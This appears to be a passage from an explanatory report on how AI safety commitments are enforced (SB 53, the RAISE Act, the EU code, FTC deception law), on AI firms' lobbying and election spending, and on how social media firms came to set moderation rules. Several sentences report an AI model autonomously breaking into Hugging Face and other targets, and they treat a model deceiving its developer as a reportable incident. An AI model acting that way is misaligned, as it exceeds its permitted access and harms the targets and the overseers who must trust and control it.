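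| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle safety risks, and an anonymous channel | No section of its own | EU whistleblower law, and a promise in the code not to retaliate |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

The biggest change under SB 53 is that a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state attorney general can now enforce promises that companies could once drop quietly.

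Under SB 53, the company still decides what to promise. Its framework must describe how it sets thresholds and what it does when a model reaches one, but the law doesn't set the thresholds or require a pause. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause would therefore have been lawful even if the promise had been in an SB 53 framework. The promise was instead in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document separate from the framework it wrote to comply with the law. A company that does this can keep its ambitious promises out of the document that is legally enforceable.

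The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act lets a regulator, the European Commission, order a developer to restrict a dangerous model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Even so, developers who follow the code decide for themselves, at least at first, how much risk is acceptable.

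The rules on incidents also have gaps. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may not qualify unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European rules look broader because the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers have five days to report.

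The American fines are tiny for a large AI company. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, so a company could easily gain more than that by breaking a rule. If that rate held for a year, the maximum European fine would be about $2 billion. SB 53 probably works more through embarrassment, lawsuits and the caution of company lawyers than through its fines.

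Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. When a framework is unclear, the company that wrote it can use the ambiguity to defend itself against such accusations.

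Private lawyers have also used SB 53. Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face attack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and cites SB 53 to argue that a model's autonomy doesn't excuse its developer. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law instead, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

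### When a broken promise counts as deception

Consumer protection law may also reach promises that no AI statute covers, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any business that deceives its customers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, which roughly means that it could affect what the consumer does.

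The FTC would have a strong case against a company that advertised that an independent auditor had found its safety controls effective when the auditor had found serious faults. The advertisement would be false, a reasonable customer would believe it, and a bank might choose the product because of it. The FTC would have a weak case against a company that merely said it believed in audits and then never arranged any. The December dates make a broken commitment easier to prove, because anyone can find out whether a company hired an auditor by the 31st. But the dates came from a White House statement, and the FTC would need to show that the company itself had misled its customers.

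The idea of enforcing AI promises this way dates from the first White House commitments. Four days after companies signed them, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could already enforce them.

A first offence of this kind usually leads to an order rather than a fine. The company agrees to change its conduct and risks large penalties if it later breaks the order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook accepted an order the next year, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated that order. The process can therefore lead to a heavy penalty, but in this case it took about eight years.

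The FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. The marketing materials matter because a deception case depends on comparing what a company told customers with what it knew. Later in October, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC hasn't announced any violation.

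FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when their cybersecurity tests lead to real hacks. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that he has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would shut out competitors. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps manage an agreement that the FTC might one day have to enforce.

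How aggressively the Federal Trade Commission enforces the law depends on who runs it. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that customers could use it to write fake reviews. Under new leadership, the agency set the order aside in December 2025, partly because the order didn't fit the White House's plans for AI, according to Mintz (2026). In July 2026 the agency proposed treating hidden ideological aims in a chatbot as deception. A future chairman might give broken safety promises more or less attention.

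Deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it punishes a company that promises a safeguard and doesn't deliver it, but not a rival that promised nothing. Careful lawyers will respond by making promises vaguer, and the accord's use of "believe" and "should" may already be an example. SB 53 handles this problem better because it requires large developers to publish a framework.

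### Pledges outside the United States

The closest international counterpart to the accord is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories agreed to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that a safety group thought it was too weak.

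Sharing alerts would fill a gap, since some of the summer's targets didn't know that a model had broken in. But the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, did not sign. Google and Meta signed the accord in Washington but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. Companies can evidently choose among pledges based on the text and who else has signed.

Another pledge followed within a month. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the firms that agreed to ten principles for responsible AI after King Charles III invited them to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. So many overlapping pledges make it harder for outsiders to track what each company has promised, and easier for a company to present a new signature as progress.

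### Building block or substitute?

Cato argues for the accord because it is flexible. Detailed technical rules written by legislators may be out of date within a year, while a promise to have working controls and an outside audit can last through several generations of models. Cato also thinks the FTC gives the promise some force. National Law Review suggests a way to turn the accord into a statute. Congress would require the controls and audits, a regulator would set minimum standards for auditors, and companies would work out much of the technical detail.

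Cato also has doubts about the accord, because a new developer that never signed has no duty to follow it, and smaller companies had no part in writing rules that might later bind them. Without penalties, the accord may be too weak to restrain a company, yet it also doesn't limit what the government may do to a signatory that falls short. Cato fears that officials could use this vagueness to punish companies they dislike, and cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

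Critics think the accord mainly relieves the pressure for a law. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary from AI Central, points out that the companies had publicly called for stronger measures that same month. It also warns that a law based on the accord would suit its signatories, which already have safety teams and board committees, and burden smaller rivals that would have to create them.

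The federal government's record supports the critics. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the testing scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and that Johnson dismissed a House task force's earlier proposals as obsolete.

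Still, a promise can only replace a law that would otherwise have passed, and Congress was deadlocked before anyone drafted the accord. The situation fits fairly well with Maxwell and colleagues' theory of voluntary pollution cuts, in which companies don't have to offer much to avoid a law when the public finds it hard to get one. Eight in ten American adults said in a recent poll that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but turning that opinion into a statute is slow and expensive.

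Whether promises become law seems to depend more on a legislature's readiness to act than on how the promises are worded. Legislatures in California and New York were ready, and the frameworks that companies had already published gave them something workable to require. Those frameworks also affected the content of the laws, which mostly require documents and procedures that leading companies already had and leave out limits that those companies had never accepted.

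Some regulators have acted without waiting for AI laws. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The requirement protects some potential victims but doesn't make the models safer.

### Could AI companies regulate one another?

Five months before the accord, Thomas (2026) proposed something between a voluntary promise and ordinary regulation in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, wants the kind of supervised self-regulation that American finance uses. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms.

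A firm that wants to trade securities for the public has to join FINRA. FINRA drafts rules on matters such as record-keeping, fraud and the treatment of customers, and the SEC can approve, reject or change them. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger ones go through public comment first, which often takes a few months. FINRA inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as the SEC's.

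AI already has an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but according to Thomas it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and a government agency to oversee it. Thomas proposes that Congress create the agency and require every developer above a certain size to join the forum. If a member's model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the member would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could step in if the forum did nothing.

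Compulsory membership addresses the problem in the two-company game, because a developer that spends more time testing no longer loses customers to one that rushes. It would also lower the risk of an antitrust lawsuit. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they might be sued if they agreed among themselves to delay their releases. Rules that a federal agency has approved under a statute would carry much less of that risk.

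FINRA's history also shows how self-regulation can fail. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' own association, was supposed to police them. The SEC then required more outsiders on the association's board. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud, had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his firm was a member of the association for decades.

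Thomas argues that a body with perhaps a dozen members would be easier to watch than one with thousands. That may be true for the supervising agency, but a small body depends more on each member. FINRA can expel a brokerage without much effect on the market or its own budget. An AI body that suspended OpenAI's main product would cut off hundreds of millions of users and act against one of its largest funders, which would also have a seat on its board. The power to expel is also legally uncertain. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power on its own.

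Technical knowledge is another difference. A FINRA inspector can compare a broker's records with a long-standing rule, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. Thomas expects staff on loan from the laboratories to help write and update the tests. They would know the most about the models but would then return to the companies whose products they had judged. Foreign developers could still stay outside the scheme.

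A supervised body would still be a large improvement on the accord, because a regulator could overrule the companies. It would also need an act of Congress. Thomas thinks a bargain is possible, since companies want a national law that overrides state laws, safety advocates want enforceable rules, and neither side can get what it wants without the other.

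## How do AI companies influence the laws that would bind them?

AI companies meet legislators, comment on draft rules, hire lobbyists and fund election campaigns. Most of this is legal, and some of it is useful because officials need technical knowledge that companies have. It is harmful when it leads to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry rather than the public.

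*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence helped bring it about. This excludes cases where a company talks legislators out of an unworkable rule or lobbies for a bad rule and fails.

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues also count it as capture when companies weaken or prevent rules. People can therefore accuse an AI company of seeking capture whether it supports or opposes a law. They will also disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts in the study named 14 goals for AI regulation.

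### What the experts described

In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Wei showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
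| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' admiration for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, favours | 4 |

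A former congressional staffer told Wei that companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do. Another expert thought that voluntary safety policies set the agenda for regulation. California and New York did later base their laws on companies' own safety frameworks. Two experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act.

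Interviews can reveal dinners and private conversations that don't appear in any public register. But the numbers show only how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a law. The list may have prompted some answers, the sample wasn't random, and Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy.

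*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This is partial evidence that companies aren't swamping regulators with technical material, and it makes written comments alone an unlikely route to capture. The comments are little guide to what happens in private meetings, and a company may prefer not to put its best information in a public document.

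*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 examples of capture patterns in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But some regulation does stifle innovation, so the argument is evidence of capture only if it is wrong and officials acted on it.

### Lobbying budgets

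Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington from July to September 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*). Those three figures add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the total at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, but that doesn't fully explain it because both totals cover the same three companies. POGO may have counted some spending that the companies' own figures leave out.

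Companies don't all lobby for less regulation. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Anthropic lobbied on many issues, including export controls and a bill to make data centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay.

Lobbying costs these companies little relative to their revenue. Anthropic's lobbying spending for the quarter equals about 15 minutes of its revenue. Access may matter more than the amount spent. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

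Companies declare their yearly EU lobbying budgets in the EU's transparency register. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) found that the 23 biggest technology companies and associations declared €73 million, up 58% since 2020. Meta declared more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These budgets cover privacy and competition law as well as AI. The figures are also unreliable, because officials check few entries. LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate influence, suspects some large companies declare too little, and it removed 16 entries that looked implausibly high.

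The European Commission held five workshops before proposing a package in November 2025 that would loosen parts of the AI Act and data protection law. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations. LobbyControl also found that the proposal closely matched the industry's demands. However, the Commission may have wanted much the same thing anyway, since a 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, an adviser to the Commission, had already singled out the AI Act for deregulation.

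### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes, and would have created a state body to oversee them. Anthropic asked Wiener to drop that body and focus on holding developers responsible after a disaster. In August, Wiener removed the body from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

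Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Anthropic then tentatively supported the bill. Elon Musk supported it too, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged at the federal level. The legislature passed the bill with much of what Anthropic wanted in the text, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it was too broad and could stifle innovation.

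Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied mainly on disclosure. An early version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they met certain federal or European commitments. The final law allows something similar only for incident reports, where the state may accept a federal standard instead of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while trade groups such as Chamber of Progress lobbied against it.

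New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Jack Clark of Anthropic said it was too broad and worried about its fines for smaller companies. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that it covered only the largest developers. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated the final version, which dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

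All three bills moved away from limiting what developers may release or penalizing them before harm occurs, and towards disclosure or smaller fines. Companies wanted most of these changes, but some academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed SB 1047, and an expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto recommended more transparency. Companies therefore got much of what they asked for, but legislators might have acted the same way if the companies had stayed silent.

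### One national rule

Many technology companies want federal preemption, a national law or order that overrides state laws. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules in March 2025. That summer, Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing such rules, which Amodei publicly opposed. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). A second attempt failed that December.

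President Trump then signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development or penalising a developer when someone else used its model to break the law, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

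The companies' clearest success came in Colorado. Its 2024 law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May the state replaced the law before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version mainly requires companies to give people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

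The most serious proposal in Congress offered the states' supporters federal audits of AI developers in exchange for limits on state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. It would also have required large developers to undergo an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

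Trahan is now rewriting the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would set a national minimum, but companies would still have to follow stricter rules in states such as California. Until now, companies that mainly want consistent rules and companies that mainly want weaker ones could both support preemption. Both have reason to dislike this version, because under it only a stricter national law could make the states' rules consistent.

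### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter AI regulation | Light regulation under one national law |
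| Backers include | Dario Amodei and, through an allied non-profit, Anthropic | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the company barred the group from spending the gift on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift for other work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Axios also reports that Meta put $110 million into its own political groups, including $45 million to fight state AI bills.

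The networks' biggest fight was over Bores's candidacy in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg. But Lasher had promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

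Its largest bet on a competitive race in November also failed. It spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First lost seven of its 17 races, but its winners included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law.

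The win rates of Leading the Future (85%) and Public First (59%) are almost no evidence of their influence, because a group can win often by supporting likely winners. If a group supports 48 candidates who each have an 85% chance of winning without its help, about 41 of them will win even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future did support many candidates in safe seats, and Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A group that supports underdogs could lose most of its races and still change more results than one that supports favorites.

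Backing a winning candidate doesn't guarantee the policies a funder wants, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But the spending can also influence politicians who receive none of it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress and used to work for Google, told Rogelberg that it is partly a signal to other politicians about what happens to those who lead on AI regulation. If a legislator quietly drops a bill to avoid Bores's fate, election results won't show that influence.

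The signal may have backfired this time. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Sam Altman said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Even so, regulation is easier to block than to enact, because a bill has to pass the House, usually win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so a few friendly members of either party could still block a law.

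### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

There are sound economic reasons to suspect that leading companies support safety laws to burden smaller rivals. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, auditors and a safety team whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose these cost $10 million a year. That is about 0.015% of Anthropic's latest annualized revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million. Large companies can also ask legislators to require exactly the precautions they already take. The former congressional staffer whom Wei interviewed described this motive. AI Central argued in September that the frontier companies' whole safety campaign imposes costs that only they can absorb.

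The laws don't fit this theory well. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53, the RAISE Act and June's federal draft would spare the start-up in the example nearly all of these costs. The cost of training a frontier model is also a much higher barrier for a small company than paperwork. Companies using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three of Wei's interviews, and one expert dismissed regulatory barriers as irrelevant beside billion-dollar training runs. Most of the experts worried that companies would get rules that were too weak.

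The companies' behaviour also fits poorly with the idea that safety laws protect large developers. If they did, all of those developers should want them, yet Google, Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047. OpenAI has since dropped its opposition to California's safety bills, according to AI Central, while Meta has funded a campaign against state laws. The laws burden even the companies that support them. The June draft would have given auditors full access to Anthropic's records, staff and systems. Anthropic's support for regulation has also helped to make it enemies in Washington.

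A narrower suspicion is more plausible, which is that supporting SB 53 may give Anthropic an advantage over Meta or xAI. Complying with the law costs Anthropic less than it costs a rival of similar size with weaker safety practices, because Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework. But any law that requires good conduct favours companies that already behave well, and that is partly its purpose. The advantage becomes a problem if the required practices do little for safety.

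The exemptions also have limits. A developer that earns more than $500 million takes on the main duties all at once, even though its largest competitors may earn more than a hundred times as much. Open-weight developers of any size could have trouble following some rules, since they can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. AI Central's warning about turning the White House accord into law is stronger, because the accord has no exemption for small developers.

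Opponents of regulation have their own reasons to talk about small companies. *Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can warn about capture to avoid being regulated. Keith reports that at a panel in December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued that inconsistent state laws would be especially costly for smaller businesses. That is true of some state technology laws, such as those on age verification. But the frontier safety laws in California and New York largely exempt small developers, and the association's members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

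## How did social media companies come to set the rules for online speech?

A platform's content policy is its set of rules for what users may post and what the company removes, demotes or recommends. In the United States, companies have written these policies with little direction from the government, mainly because of a law that Congress passed in 1996, eight years before Facebook launched.

### Section 230

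*The New Governors* (Klonick, 2018), a study of how Facebook, YouTube and Twitter moderate speech, explains that two court decisions in New York discouraged online services from removing offensive material. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for a libel on one of its forums, partly because it didn't review what people posted. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, which deleted some posts and used filtering software, as the publisher of everything on its site.

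Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. One provision bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. Another provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that a service keeps its protection even after someone tells it about a libel. The judges reasoned that a company facing liability after every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about.

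Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. These limits help explain why platforms automated their checks for child abuse images and pirated videos early on.

The First Amendment also gives companies freedom, because it stops the government from censoring people but doesn't stop a private company. Users whose posts a company deletes usually can't invoke it. The Supreme Court added in 2024 that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed can be protected speech, which makes it hard for a state to order a company to carry posts it doesn't want. A platform can therefore usually keep or delete a post without legal risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* (2019) describes the outcome as "a mostly self-policing industry".

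### From one page to eighty

Section 230 also allowed companies to do nothing. Klonick interviewed former managers and studied leaked documents to find out why and how the companies built elaborate moderation systems instead.

In mid-2006 a team of ten at YouTube worked around the clock from a one-page list of things to remove, such as animal abuse and nudity. Facebook's moderators still had only about a page of rules in 2009. One of them said her early training amounted to taking down whatever made her feel bad. This worked tolerably while most moderators and users were American college students, but stopped working as Facebook gained users worldwide and hired contractors in other countries, whom it could not expect to share the same instincts.

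Dave Willner, who led the change at Facebook, wrote a first draft of about 15,000 words in 2009. By 2018 the internal rules were more than 80 pages long. Willner wanted any two moderators to reach the same decision, so he replaced value judgements with things they could observe. For instance, moderators treated a threat as credible and removed the post if it included three of the following four details, a time, a place, a method and a target. They would remove a threat to stab a named person at a particular party, but not a threat to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve.

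Detailed rules are more consistent than instinct, but they can produce odd results. Facebook allowed attacks on institutions and banned attacks on groups of people, so a user could write "I hate Islam" but not "I hate Muslims".

The system came to resemble a court system in some ways. Moderators passed difficult cases to more senior staff, and repeat offenders faced longer suspensions. When Klonick was writing, Facebook users could appeal against the loss of a profile or page but not the removal of a single post. Facebook began to allow appeals over posts in April 2018.

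### Who could get a rule changed

Klonick concludes that companies moderate partly out of a sense of responsibility but mainly to protect advertising revenue. Users leave a site full of abuse, but they also lose trust in one that deletes too much. Twitter long had the fewest rules of the three platforms. It tightened them in 2015, after a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry damaged its reputation.

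Governments had a different kind of leverage because they could block a site. YouTube agreed to hide videos insulting Thailand's king from viewers there. It also agreed to hide videos mocking Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, from viewers in Turkey. When Turkey demanded their removal worldwide, YouTube refused, and Turkey blocked the site.

Press coverage worked best for people who were already prominent. In 2016 Facebook removed a famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, first from a Norwegian author's page and then from the prime minister's. After a newspaper editor protested on his front page, Facebook restored the picture within hours. According to Klonick, Facebook had probably removed the same photograph thousands of times without restoring it for anyone less famous.

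Advertisers have less power over a platform that has many of them. More than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020. Facebook made some concessions, but its revenue kept growing because it had millions of smaller advertisers.

Klonick relies heavily on people who built these systems, and they may remember their motives as better than they were. She recommends that platforms improve their own procedures before Congress considers changing Section 230. That advice assumes companies will keep wanting to meet their users' expectations.

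### Europe's hate speech code

European governments had stricter speech laws than the United States and wanted platforms to apply them. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary code of conduct with the European Commission. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025) describes it as a three-page document with 12 commitments. The main commitment was to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts that broke the law.

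The Commission tested the code by asking independent organisations to report posts and record what happened. Agence Europe gives the results for 2016, and the Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) describes the decline after 2020. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* gives the latest figures.

| Monitoring round | Reports reviewed within a day | Reported posts removed |
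|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| Late 2025 (new method) | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The improvement up to 2020 suggests that a specific promise with a regular public test can change how a company behaves. But companies may have tried harder while they knew they were being tested. EUbusiness reports that a similar test outside the official period in 2020 found lower removal rates at some companies.

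The Commission proposed a binding law in December 2020, and the scores fell in the next two rounds. Maxwell and colleagues' theory would predict this, since an effort to forestall a law loses much of its purpose once the law is coming. The timing could also be a coincidence. The companies still kept their main promise after 2020, because it only required them to review more than half of the reports within a day.

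A higher removal rate isn't always better, either. The organisations that report posts can be wrong about the law, and the test doesn't count lawful posts that platforms delete. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every platform tested in the latest round except X (formerly Twitter) considered a significant share of the reports disputed or mistaken. The Commission warns against comparing that round with earlier ones.

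### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google and Twitter signed a separate EU code on disinformation in 2018. They promised to cut advertising revenue for sites that spread falsehoods, label political advertisements and help researchers and fact-checkers. It is harder to test how platforms handle disinformation than how they handle hate speech, because much disinformation is legal and nobody can send a platform a sample of posts with agreed answers. The Commission therefore relied largely on the companies' own reports, and in 2020 it complained that these reports were inconsistent and hard to verify.

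A longer version followed in 2022, but any signatory could leave, and Twitter did in May 2023. Google stayed but told the Commission in January 2025 that it wouldn't add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos. The Commission then attached both codes to its platform law, the Digital Services Act. Signing is still voluntary, but independent auditors now check every year whether the largest signatories keep their commitments.

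### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now Meta, gave outsiders more authority than its rivals did. Its Oversight Board, which issued its first decisions in January 2021, consists of academics, lawyers, journalists and former politicians. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but Meta can reject its recommendations for changing the rules.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta can't easily take that money back, so the board can criticise Meta without risking the funding it already has, but Meta decides whether to add more.

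By the end of 2025, the board had decided roughly 200 cases and made more than 300 recommendations. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals from users and issued only about a dozen full decisions, so its influence depends mostly on the recommendations. By the board's count, Meta had fully or partly carried out about three-quarters of them, or reported that work was under way.

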